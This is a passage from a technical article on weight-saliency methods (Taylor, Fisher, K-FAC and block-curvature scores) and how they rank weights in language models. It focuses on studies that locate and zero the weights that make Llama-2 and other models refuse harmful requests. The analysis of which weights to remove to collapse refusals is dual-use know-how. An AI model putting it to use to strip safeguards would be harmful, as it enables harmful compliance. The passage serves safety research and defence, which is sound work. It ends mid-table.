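Few comparable checks exist for language models, and the closest concerns quantization (rounding weights to fewer bits) rather than removal. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits and compared the measured change in loss with the first two terms of the Taylor expansion. The loss rose by 0.100, while the first-order term predicted a rise of 0.0009 and the second-order term was −0.00006. When they rounded one layer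 at a time, the two terms together wrongly predicted a fall in loss for eight of the sixteen layers.

The second-order term is negative because Hu and colleagues' formula for the Fisher information, which can't be negative, has a stray minus sign. Correcting it would barely change the prediction. They mainly blame the Taylor expansion, arguing that rounding moves the weights outside the small region where the expansion holds, but their own measurements suggest that the problem is the curvature estimate.

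They also moved the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values. If the loss is quadratic along this path, subtracting the first-order term from the measured change and dividing by the square of the fraction moved should always give the same number. It gives between 0.089 and 0.099 for every fraction from 0.005 to 1. The loss was therefore close to quadratic over the whole distance, but the Fisher estimate of its curvature was about 1,500 times too small. (At a fraction of 0.001 the figure falls to 0.06, but there the measured change was $9.54 \times 10^{-7}$, only four steps between adjacent 32-bit numbers for a loss between 2 and 4.)

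Cancellation between tokens could explain the small estimate. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) notes that in a trained model the gradients of individual tokens largely cancel when averaged, even if the losses on those tokens would change a lot. The formula in Hu and colleagues' study squares the gradient of a whole passage, so the token gradients can cancel before the squaring.

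Predictions can be far too small and still rank the layers usefully. Across the sixteen layers, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured changes is about 0.69. It drops to about 0.24 when the prediction uses only the Fisher term, with its sign corrected. Sixteen layers are too few for firm conclusions, but in this test most of the useful information about order came from the gradient.

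Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, tested the weights ranked highest by $-w_i g_i$, the first-order prediction of the change in loss after removing a weight. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 of these weights brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tasks they tested. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did much less damage. A first-order score can therefore find weights that a language model needs.

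The sign of the score was unreliable. Datta and colleagues also removed the weights with the most negative scores. The first-order term predicts that removing these weights will lower the loss, but the models collapsed too. The researchers measured task accuracy, not the loss they had used for scoring, so this isn't a direct comparison. The result is still a warning for safety studies that use the sign to separate weights that promote harmful answers from weights that suppress them. Such studies should remove weights from both ends of the ranking.

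Scores can correlate strongly with the measured effects of removal for larger parts of a language model, such as feed-forward blocks. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) scored how strongly each component feeds later ones, then cut those connections and measured the change in perplexity. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, the Spearman correlations between score and change within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96. However, the study did not score individual weights, and its score was not a Taylor approximation. None of these studies compares a second-order ranking of weights with measured removals in a language model, and no other work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

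### A confident refusal

Setting a weight to zero often changes it much more than rounding does. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added random noise to the weights of OLMo language models and compared the loss with a quadratic approximation. The two agreed for small amounts of noise, but with large amounts of noise the actual loss was substantially higher than the approximation. Derivations of saliency scores often avoid this problem by assuming that weight changes are small. *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025), for example, makes this assumption before calling the Hessian's diagonal a "reliable indicator" of sensitivity.

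Refusals are a case where this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and let the margin $m$ be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. The probability of refusal is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so the loss on a refusal is

$$L(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

If removing a weight lowers the margin by $a$, the second-order prediction for the change in loss is

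$$\Delta L \approx \frac{a}{1+e^m} + \frac{a^2}{2}\,\frac{e^m}{(1+e^m)^2}$$

Suppose weight A contributes 8 units of margin on a plainly harmful request, where $m = 7$, and weight B contributes 2 units on a borderline request, where $m = 1$.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal before removal | 99.9% | 73% |
| Probability of refusal after removal | 27% | 27% |
| First-order term | 0.007 | 0.538 |
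| Second-order term | 0.029 | 0.393 |
| Predicted change in loss | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Actual change in loss | 1.31 | 1.00 |

The prediction ranks weight B far above weight A, but removing A does more damage. Both terms of the expansion rank B above A, so changing their relative contributions would not correct the order. The derivatives at $m = 7$, where the loss is almost flat, contain almost no information about the steep rise in loss further away. A defender who protected only the top-scoring weights could leave A unprotected.

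High confidence doesn't always make a ranking unreliable. The VGG-16 network trained on birds had a training loss of only 0.0046, yet the diagonal score still had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effects of removal. The score is averaged over examples, which can include less confident ones with larger derivatives. The ranking is most likely to be wrong for weights that act only on prompts the model refuses with near certainty.

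Scoring the margin instead of the loss would fix this example, since the effects would be 8 and 2, but it can overrate other weights. For example, a weight that contributes 5 units where $m = 7$ would also outrank B, although removing it leaves an 88% chance of refusal.

A slower but more accurate method measures the gradient at several points as a weight is shrunk to zero. Hu and colleagues applied the same approach to quantization. They predicted a rise in loss of 0.1026 with 32 points and 0.1042 with four, against a measured rise of 0.1024. For weight A, gradients at the midpoints of four equal steps predict a rise of 1.28, and the actual rise was 1.31. Computing a separate path for every weight would take far too long, but a researcher can shrink all the located weights together and get each one's gradient at every point.

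Comparing the effects of halving and removing a weight is also a quick way to test whether the second-order expansion has failed. Removing the weight moves it twice as far as halving it, so if both terms of the expansion are positive, the predicted change in loss can be at most four times as large. Halving weight A raises the loss by 0.048 and removing it raises the loss by 1.31, which is 27 times as much. So the expansion can't be right over that distance.

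### Flat minima

A more general objection applies even when the model is at an exact minimum of its loss. Some minima are degenerate, meaning that the second derivative is zero in at least one direction. If a weight lies along such a direction, its diagonal score is zero, and higher-order terms decide what happens when it is removed. For example, let

$$L(x, y) = (x-1)^4 + 0.05\,(y-1)^2$$

The minimum is at $x = y = 1$. The diagonal score predicts that removing $x$ won't change the loss and that removing $y$ will raise it by 0.05. Removing $x$ actually raises the loss by 1, twenty times as much as removing $y$.

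If $H_{ii}$ is zero at a minimum of the loss, a full Hessian would not help detect the effect of removing weight $i$. Its entries satisfy $H_{ij}^2 \le H_{ii} H_{jj}$ there, so every interaction between weight $i$ and the other weights is also zero. First-order scores fail too, because the gradient is zero. For a smooth loss, the third derivative along that weight must also be zero, so the fourth-order term is the first that can show an increase in loss.

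The diagonal score can be accurate even at a degenerate minimum. Suppose a model's output is the product $ab$ of two weights, the target is $c$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - c)^2$. At a minimum, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has a flat direction, but one that involves both weights. The diagonal score for $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2b^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$, which is exactly how much the loss rises when $a$ is removed. The score goes wrong when the loss is flat along individual weights, and a Hessian can have many flat directions without this being the case.

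Weights that keep a unit off can be flat in this way. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. Suppose its input is $0.5 + wx$, with $w = -1$ and $x = 1$ on all the calibration data. The total is −0.5, so the unit is off, and every derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero because small changes to $w$ have no effect. But setting $w$ to zero turns the unit on with an output of 0.5. If that output makes the model comply with a harmful request, the weight is relevant to safety even though no Taylor expansion of the loss can detect it. Halving the weight doesn't reveal this either, because the total input only rises to zero and the unit stays off.

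## Removing many weights at once

Safety researchers usually zero thousands of weights together and predict the effect by adding up the weights' separate scores. This sum leaves out the interaction $H_{ij} w_i w_j$ between each pair of removed weights, so the actual damage can be much smaller or much larger than predicted, even if every score is correct.

### Correct scores with a wrong total

In the earlier three-weight network, weights 1 and 2 are 0.5 and −0.5. Each has curvature 4, and the Hessian entry that links them is 3.8. The diagonal score correctly predicts that removing either one alone raises the loss by 0.5, so the predicted cost of removing both is 1.0. The full second-order cost is

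$$\Delta L = \tfrac{1}{2}(4)(0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4)(-0.5)^2 + (3.8)(0.5)(-0.5) = 1.0 - 0.95 = 0.05$$

If weight 2 were 0.5 instead, with the same Hessian, the last term would be +0.95 and the cost would be 1.95.

| Weights removed | Sum of diagonal scores | Cost with opposite signs | Cost with both positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

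When weights 1 and 2 have opposite signs, removing both barely changes the loss, while removing weight 3 with either of them increases it by 0.905. A researcher looking for the two most important weights would still pick 1 and 2, which is the worst available choice.

With both weights positive, the pair is partly redundant. The loss depends mostly on their sum, and removing one weight still leaves half of that sum. At a minimum of a quadratic loss, removing two weights with equal scores can raise the loss by at most four times as much as removing one of them. Here that limit is 2.0, and removing both weights raises the loss by 1.95.

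Real backups can far exceed that limit. Suppose a model refuses a request with a margin of 10, and two components supply 5 each. Removing either one leaves a 99.3% chance of refusal and raises the loss by 0.007. Removing both leaves a 50% chance and raises the loss by 0.69, which is 52 times the sum of the separate effects. Measuring the effect of removing one component at a time would miss this, because each component is unimportant while the other remains. A full Hessian would miss it too, since the second-order prediction for removing both is an increase of only 0.003.

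Optimal Brain Surgeon scores are especially misleading for redundant weights. *EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three weights of 1, two of which interact strongly. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives those two a score of 0.01 each, so the predicted increase in loss from removing both is 0.02. The actual increase is 1.99, because each score assumes that the other weight remains and can compensate. Optimal Brain Damage selects a different pair, with a predicted increase of 0.75 and an actual increase of 0.76.

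Once a researcher has chosen a set of weights to remove, a single Hessian-vector product is enough to account for their interactions. If the vector $v$ holds the values of the removed weights and zeros elsewhere, the second-order estimate of the increase in loss is $-g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$. Zeroing the set and measuring the loss takes even less computation and captures the higher-order terms. The researcher can then split the set into random halves and remove each half separately. If removing the whole set increases the loss by far more or far less than the sum of the increases from the two halves, the interactions are too large to ignore.

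The hard part of removing many weights at once is choosing which ones to remove together, because there are too many possible sets to compare. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues) calculates that a model with 125 million weights has about $10^{37{,}628{,}749}$ possible sets. It therefore scores weights independently, as most other papers do.

### When small interactions add up

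Adding individual scores can be inaccurate for a large set of weights even when the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are small. Such a set has far more pairs than members, so the small interactions can together outweigh large individual scores. The small size of these entries is still a common defence of adding scores, and Singh and Alistarh ignore most of them on the grounds that Hessians "tend to be diagonally-dominant".

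Suppose a researcher removes 10,000 weights. The second-order estimate of the change in loss is the sum of $\tfrac{1}{2} H_{ij} w_i w_j$ over all the Hessian entries for those weights. Suppose also that each of the 10,000 diagonal terms is 1 and each of the nearly 100 million off-diagonal terms has magnitude 0.01.

The diagonal terms add up to 10,000. If the interactions have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 140. (There are 50 million pairs, each contributing 0.02, and $0.02 \times \sqrt{50{,}000{,}000} \approx 141$.) If they are all positive, they add up to about a million, or 100 times the diagonal sum. They can't all be negative at a minimum of the loss, because there the estimated increase in loss from removing the weights can't be below zero.

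Even a slight imbalance in the signs, with 50.5% of the interactions positive and 49.5% negative, brings their total to about 10,000, which doubles the increase in loss. If the signs are random, the typical error stays at 1.4% of the diagonal sum however many weights the researcher removes, but if the signs match, that percentage grows in proportion to the number removed.

Interactions between weights are more likely to share a sign in a located set than in a random one. Under the Gauss-Newton approximation, the interaction between two weights for a single output, such as the refusal margin, is positive whenever removing each weight alone would move that output in the same direction. A researcher who picks weights because they all promote refusal therefore also picks weights with positive interactions.

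Diagonal dominance in the mathematical sense would limit the problem. It requires each diagonal term to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other terms in its row. The true increase in loss could then be at most twice the diagonal sum. In the example, the other terms in each row add up to 100, so the matrix is far from dominant even though each interaction is only a hundredth of a diagonal term.

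Theory gives some support to a weaker claim, that weights in different blocks of a network interact little. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Hessian approaches a block-diagonal form as the number of output classes grows, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. A language model has one class for each token in its large vocabulary, so the result may partly apply to it. But the proof does not cover trained networks, and weights within the same block can still interact.

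### Pruning groups by single-weight scores

In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) tested the effect of pruning a group of weights by their individual scores. He trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits and repeatedly scored the 200 weights in the first layer. He computed one of the scores exactly, by setting each weight to zero in turn and measuring the change in loss. Throughout training, about 35% of these weights lowered the loss when removed individually.

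He then removed several weights at once, choosing those with the lowest exact scores. Removing two lowered the loss at every stage of training. Removing ten lowered the loss early on but usually raised it after about 1,000 training steps, sometimes by more than removing ten random weights did. The Taylor approximation can't have caused these increases, since the exact scores were measured. First- and second-order Taylor scores also did well early in training and worse later, with occasional large spikes in the loss.

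Overcorrection is one likely explanation. Suppose an output is too high by 1, the loss is half the squared error, and ten weights each add 0.5 to the output. Removing any one of them lowers the loss by 0.375, so the ten scores add up to a predicted fall of 3.75. But removing all ten makes the output too low by 4 and raises the loss by 7.5. Overcorrection could also explain why language models collapsed when Datta and colleagues removed the weights with the most negative first-order scores.

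Ranking by the absolute value of the score worked much better than ranking by the signed score, and ranking by magnitude worked best in most cases. Evci suggests that weights with little effect in either direction also depend less on other weights. Ranking by magnitude has another advantage when removing small weights, because the interaction $H_{ij} w_i w_j$ shrinks as the weights get smaller. This helps compression, which removes small weights, but not safety researchers who remove the top-ranked weights.

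Evci's second-order score was not a fair test of including interactions between weights, because it added each weight's interactions with all the other weights, as if he were removing the whole network. It should have included only interactions with the other weights being removed.

### Scoring again after each step

Removing a few weights at a time and recomputing the scores captures interactions without computing any off-diagonal entries. In the three-weight network, removing weight 1 changes the gradient for weight 2 from zero to $3.8 \times (-0.5) = -1.9$. The score for weight 2, $-g_2 w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{22} w_2^2$, becomes −0.45, and the total for the pair is 0.05, which is correct. If weight 2 is positive instead, its new score is 1.45 and the total is 1.95, which is also correct.

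This works only if the score includes the gradient. A purely diagonal score would still be 0.5 for weight 2 after the first removal, since the curvature hasn't changed. This is one reason the gradient term helped Laurent and colleagues when they pruned in many small steps.

Rescoring after a removal can also reveal backup components. In the example with a refusal margin of 10, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.000045. Removing the first component reduces the margin to 5 and makes the slope about 150 times steeper, at 0.0067. The remaining component's first-order score rises by the same factor, so it may appear near the top of the ranking.

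Each pruning step requires another pass over the calibration data to rescore the remaining weights. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues used five steps to prune single weights and up to 40 to prune whole rows and columns. Removing 50,000 weights one at a time would take 50,000 rounds of scoring, so researchers have to remove them in groups. Weights within a group can still interact.

### Curvature in blocks

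Singh and Alistarh's method, WoodFisher, keeps the interactions within blocks of weights and ignores those between blocks. It uses the empirical Fisher, which is an average of the products $\nabla\ell_n \nabla\ell_n^\top$ over examples. Each example adds one simple term to the matrix, so WoodFisher can update the inverse directly:

$$\hat F_{n+1}^{-1} = \hat F_n^{-1} - \frac{\hat F_n^{-1}\, \nabla\ell_{n+1} \nabla\ell_{n+1}^\top\, \hat F_n^{-1}}{N + \nabla\ell_{n+1}^\top \hat F_n^{-1}\, \nabla\ell_{n+1}}, \qquad \hat F_0^{-1} = \lambda^{-1} I$$

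Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible. The running time grows as $mcd$ for $m$ examples, $d$ weights and blocks of $c$ weights. Singh and Alistarh found that 100 to 400 examples were usually enough. For a model with eight billion weights, storing every block at once would take 32 terabytes with blocks of 1,000 weights, compared with 32 gigabytes for only the diagonal.

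WoodFisher was tested without retraining on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 weights. It beat magnitude pruning by about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 70% of the weights removed, and by about 10 points with 80% removed. The pruned network's accuracy rose steadily as WoodFisher's block size increased from 20 weights to 37,000. The diagonal Fisher did worse than magnitude pruning once more than 30% of the weights were removed, even though it was estimated from 16,000 examples and WoodFisher needed only 1,000.

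WoodFisher also adjusts the remaining weights, so these results don't show how much of its lead comes from choosing better weights to remove. It still ranks weights by their individual Surgeon scores, and it sums the adjustments calculated for each removal. With retraining, its lead over magnitude nearly vanished at moderate sparsity. In ResNet-50 with 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 75.21% for WoodFisher and 75.15% for magnitude.

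Blocks of 1,000 weights would miss almost all the interactions in a typical located set. If 50,000 located weights were scattered at random among eight billion, only about 156 of their 1.25 billion pairs would fall in the same block. Real located sets are probably more clustered, but a researcher should count the pairs that share a block before relying on the method.

Larger components such as attention heads are easier to handle because a model has far fewer of them than weights. BERT-base has about 37,000 such components and 110 million weights. Bao and colleagues start from a selection based on the diagonal Fisher, then use Fisher blocks that each cover a whole layer to test swaps between selected and unselected components. The drawback of working with larger components is that a head may contain both safety-relevant weights and weights that the model needs for other things.

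### How K-FAC compresses a layer's interactions

K-FAC makes much larger blocks practical to compute, each covering a whole weight matrix. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) introduced it as a way to train networks faster.

Take a layer with inputs $a$ and outputs $s = Wa$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient for the weight from input $q$ to output $k$ is $\delta_k a_q$. The Fisher entry for that weight and the weight from input $r$ to output $l$ is therefore

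$$F_{(k,q),(l,r)} = \mathbb{E}[\delta_k a_q\, \delta_l a_r] = \mathbb{E}[\delta_k \delta_l \; a_q a_r]$$

K-FAC then assumes that the products of gradients are statistically independent of the products of inputs, so that the average splits in two:

$$F_{(k,q),(l,r)} \approx \mathbb{E}[\delta_k \delta_l]\; \mathbb{E}[a_q a_r] = G_{kl}\, A_{qr}$$

In matrix form, $F \approx G \otimes A$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC stores only $G$ and $A$, which together hold about 34 million numbers.

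The usual version also ignores all interactions between layers. The 2015 paper defends this mainly for the inverse of the Fisher, which it needs for training. In a small digit classifier, the largest entries of the inverse linked weights in the same or neighbouring layers, but the Fisher itself did not have this pattern. The estimated effect of zeroing weights without adjusting the rest depends on the Fisher itself, so the defence is weaker for safety work.

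The paper calls the split between inputs and gradients a "major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact in realistic conditions, though it captured the coarse structure of the true Fisher in the same digit classifier. In safety work, the approximation could fail badly. Suppose an input and the gradient at an output are each 1 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere. The weight between them has a Fisher value of 0.01 if these are the same tokens and zero if the two sets don't overlap, but K-FAC gives 0.0001 in both cases. A weight connecting an input that is active only on harmful requests to an output that matters only on those requests would therefore get far too low a score on mixed calibration data.

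### Rotated coordinates

K-FAC also gives a set of directions in which the interactions disappear, at least under its own assumptions. In the three-weight network, weights 1 and 2 can be replaced by new coordinates $p = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The Hessian for these is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3.8 \\ 3.8 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 7.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

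The new coordinates don't interact, so the increases in loss from setting each to zero add up. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, $p$ is zero and $q$ is about 0.71, and removing both weights raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)(0.5) = 0.05$. With both weights at 0.5, $p$ is about 0.71 and $q$ is zero, and the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}(7.8)(0.5) = 1.95$. A diagonal score in these coordinates is correct in both cases.

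For a full layer, the directions come from the eigenvectors of the two factors, $G$ and $A$. Let $u_i$ be an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$. The matrix $u_i v_j^\top$ is a direction in weight space with curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The layer's component along it is $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$, and removing that component increases the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \lambda_i \mu_j C_{ij}^2$ to second order.

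*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced *EKFAC*, which keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces $\lambda_i \mu_j$ with the measured average of the squared gradient along each direction. This corrects the diagonal in the rotated coordinates, but it still leaves out any interactions that K-FAC failed to remove.

These calculations are practical for large models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) computes K-FAC factors for the feed-forward matrices of the seven-billion-weight OLMo-2 from about 20 million tokens, and uses the components for model editing. But each component generally involves every weight in its matrix. A researcher who locates a behaviour this way gets a list of directions, so protecting the behaviour means blocking updates along those directions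 instead of freezing a few weights.

### How well K-FAC works for pruning

Wang and colleagues pruned in rotated coordinates and then fine-tuned the network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the image classifier VGG19 had an accuracy of 61.6% before pruning. Their method removed 62% of its weights and left accuracy at 58.2%. A Surgeon method that removed whole filters in the original coordinates left accuracy at 53.1%, although it removed slightly fewer weights (58%).

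Van der Ouderaa and colleagues applied K-FAC to language models and found that adding up single-weight scores can fail abruptly. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity after removing individual weights with one cutoff for the whole model. The K-FAC diagonal method scores weights once and removes them without adjusting the rest. LLM Surgeon prunes in five steps and adjusts the remaining weights jointly.

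| Model and method | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, magnitude | 10.88 | 11.26 | 12.22 |
| OPT-6.7B, K-FAC diagonal | 36.89 | 39,928 | 19,506 |
| OPT-6.7B, LLM Surgeon | 10.86 | 10.87 | 10.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude | 5.18 | 5.37 | 6.03 |
| Llama-2-7B, K-FAC diagonal | 5.13 | 5.19 | 5.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, LLM Surgeon | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.36 |

Pruning by the K-FAC diagonal worked better than pruning by magnitude in Llama but ruined OPT-6.7B, so success in one model is weak evidence of success in another. The scores still had some use in OPT. When the researchers removed exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, perplexity was 15.55 with the K-FAC diagonal and 187.29 with magnitude. This pattern spreads the removals evenly, whereas a single cutoff can concentrate them in a few places. The collapse under a single cutoff could be due to interactions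 among clustered weights or to errors in comparing scores between layers.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that interactions matter. They removed half of Llama-2-7B in whole rows and columns, over 40 steps each time. Perplexity was 46.64 when they didn't adjust the remaining weights, 25.62 when they adjusted them for each removed row or column separately, and 15.38 when they adjusted them for all the removed rows and columns jointly. The last two methods use the same formula to choose what to remove, so most of the gap between them probably comes from interactions between the removed rows and columns.

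### Links between layers

K-FAC still ignores interactions between layers, which could include most of the pairs in a located set. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, developed a way to estimate these interactions in models with billions of weights. They gather the gradient for a group of layers into one roughly square matrix $\Gamma$. The empirical Fisher for the whole group is then exactly a sum of Kronecker products, and they keep the $r$ largest:

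$$F \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, U_i \otimes V_i$$

An iterative algorithm finds these terms without forming the full Fisher matrix. The researchers then replace the diagonal of the result with the average squared gradients. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights. With a single term, the calculation took about 40 minutes on one H100 processor for OLMo2-1B, which has one billion weights.

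The Hessian estimate is rough. In a network with about 8,000 weights, small enough to compute the true Hessian, an estimate with 16 terms reproduced 42.3% of it, measured by squared entries. An estimate with one term reproduced 17.8%, or 3.2% without the corrected diagonal. The timed runs on language models used 20 batches of text, and each batch supplied one combined gradient, so gradients from different passages could cancel before being squared.

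A study of four language models with between 350 million and seven billion weights found strong links between layers, especially between feed-forward layers and value projections. A value projection is the matrix that produces the information attention passes from one token to another. The study's plots average the Fisher over blocks of entries, so the links would look weak if the signs of those entries were random. But the change in loss from removing weights also depends on the signs of the weights, which the plots leave out.

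The estimates were tested by damaging one type of layer at a time throughout the middle of each model, either by rounding the weights to four bits or by zeroing half of them. Value projections were the most sensitive to zeroing in all four models and the most sensitive to rounding in three. In the fourth, OLMo2-1B, rounding did the most harm when applied to the feed-forward down-projections, which also had the highest values in the estimated Fisher.

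These rankings divide the rise in perplexity by the number of weights in the layer type, which favours small layers. The supplement instead reports the undivided drop in accuracy over five tests after removing 90% of the weights. By that measure, removing weights from value projections does the most damage in only one model.

| Model | Drop for value projections (points) | Largest drop (points) |
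|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 1.2 | 6.8, first feed-forward matrix |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 11.7 | 11.7, value projections |
| OLMo2-1B | 5.3 | 16.2, up-projection |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 | 34.1, gate projection |

Size doesn't fully explain the harm. In OPT-350M, the query and key projections have as many weights as the value projections, but removing weights from them did more harm. Safety researchers shouldn't assume that value projections matter most in the model they study.

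Yusupov and colleagues also damaged pairs of layer types together and subtracted the damage each type caused alone from the total. Among pairs of one attention and one feed-forward layer type, the excess was largest for those that included value projections, as their Fisher estimates had suggested. They take this as proof of a real interaction, but they measured damage in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and damaging either of two layers adds 0.5. Perplexity rises by 13.0 for each layer alone and by 34.5 for both, an excess of 8.5, even though the increases in loss add up exactly. The excess created by using perplexity is largest for the most sensitive layers. Measuring the damage in loss would separate this effect from a true interaction.

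Repair experiments also support the links. After damaging all the feed-forward layers, Yusupov and colleagues fine-tuned one type of attention layer at a time. Training the value projections recovered the most performance, and training the query or key projections recovered little. They describe the overall agreement with their estimates as strong, but they show it by comparing patterns in plots and give no correlation coefficient.

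The estimates clearly failed for the output projection, which writes the result of attention back into the model's main stream of activations. Its Fisher values were low in every model, but damaging it together with the up-projection raised perplexity substantially. The researchers suspect that a few very large activations in that stream are responsible. Small changes to the output projection barely affect the loss, but rounding or zeroing its weights could disturb those activations enough to harm the layers that depend on them.

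## Separating safety-relevant weights from generally useful ones

Even a perfect estimate of how much each weight matters for refusals would not show which weights matter only for refusals. A model that refuses to help with fraud has to parse the request, recognise that it describes a crime and compose a reply. Wei and colleagues use a similar example to argue that refusing requires general ability as well as safety training.

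The dependence also makes removal experiments harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that some weights help the model handle every kind of query, so changing them can damage refusals as a side effect. A model that stops refusing after an edit may have lost its safety behaviour or its ability to understand the query.

### Comparing scores on two kinds of data

The usual way to separate safety-relevant weights from generally useful ones is to score every weight on refusals and again on ordinary instructions, then look for weights that matter much more for refusals. Wei and colleagues use a set difference, which means they take the weights ranked highest on refusals and discard any that also rank highest on ordinary instructions. Other researchers divide one score by the other. The choice of method affects which weights are selected.

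| Weight | Score on refusals | Score on ordinary text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for grammar | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| B, used almost only for refusals | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| C, used for both | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| D, hardly used at all | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |

The refusal score alone ranks A first, which is the mistake the comparison is meant to prevent. The ratio ranks D first, although removing D would change almost nothing. A set difference that takes the top three on refusals and removes the top two on ordinary text leaves only B. But it treats C the same as A, so it can exclude weights that matter a lot for refusals because they also matter somewhat for other things.

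Any such comparison assumes that the ordinary text covers everything the researcher wants to keep. Wei and colleagues used a general collection of instructions and filtered out the safety-related ones. A weight that helps the model recognise the names of poisons would matter for refusals but hardly at all for those instructions, so it would look specific to safety. Removing it could still make the model less useful to a toxicologist, and a test of general knowledge might not detect the loss if none of its questions depend on that weight.

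Comparing two noisy rankings also produces false differences. Suppose refusals and ordinary text depend on exactly the same weights, but repeating either measurement reproduces only 80% of the top 5%. The set difference would still contain 1% of the weights, or 80 million in a model with eight billion, all of them there because of noise. A researcher can check for this by taking the set difference between two samples of ordinary text, which should be much smaller than the one between refusals and ordinary text. Noise is a concern because Li and colleagues found that the sets located with different safety datasets agreed even less after they subtracted the utility set.

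Wanda scores have a further problem, because they depend on the data only through the norm of a weight's input. Write $a_s$ for that norm on refusals and $a_u$ for the norm on ordinary text. The ratio of the two scores is $a_s/a_u$, because the weight cancels, so all the weights on one input get the same value. In a set difference, let $t_s$ and $t_u$ be the lowest scores that make the top of each ranking. A weight then enters the located set only if

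$$\frac{t_s}{a_s} \le |w| < \frac{t_u}{a_u}$$

A weight is therefore selected only if its input is relatively more active on refusals and the weight itself is neither too small nor too large. The largest weights on the same input are excluded because they also rank high on ordinary text. Comparing Wanda scores mostly finds inputs that are active during refusals.

### Weights that oppose refusal

Neither of Wei and colleagues' scores depends on the direction of a weight's effect, so a weight that reduces refusal can rank as high as one that increases it.

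Suppose 1,000 weights support refusal and 1,000 oppose it. Removing any one supporting weight raises the loss on refusals by 0.001, and removing any one opposing weight lowers it by 0.001. All 2,000 tie at the top of the ranking. To first order, removing all of them leaves the loss unchanged, while removing only the supporting weights raises it by 1. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns of such mixtures after a test that zeroed the 10,000 connections with the largest absolute scores in small language models.

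The missing sign matters little to a defender who freezes both kinds of weight, since this only freezes more weights than necessary, but a researcher who zeroes both kinds may get almost any result.

Compression researchers had good reasons to drop the sign. Evci found that ranking weights by absolute score does less damage when many are removed at once. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) argues for signed scores, because removing units with a negative average effect improved even an untrained network. But it also reports that absolute scores work better in practice, and that a single unit can have a large positive effect on some examples and a large negative effect on others. Averaging signed scores can hide these opposing effects. For example, a weight that supports refusals of weapons requests and opposes refusals of fraud requests could have an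 average score of zero, so a safety study should examine signed scores separately for each kind of request.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) keep the sign of the saliency scores for the behaviour they want to weaken and use the absolute value for the abilities they want to preserve. This makes sense because an edit should change the target behaviour in one direction and leave everything else unchanged.

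There is little direct evidence of weights that oppose refusal. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, pruned models that process both images and text, then restored some of the removed weights that ranked high on refusals. In one model, restoring a wider range of these weights raised attack success from 14.57% to 16.03%. They infer that some weights harm safety, but the difference is roughly 14 responses out of just under 1,000.

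### Removing weights from Llama-2

Most of this work starts from Wei and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, two models with extensive safety training. The researchers scored the weights using refusals that the 7B model had written. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six standard tests of reading, common sense and school science. The table shows results for the 7B model, with attack success measured on plain harmful requests.

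| Weights removed | Attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
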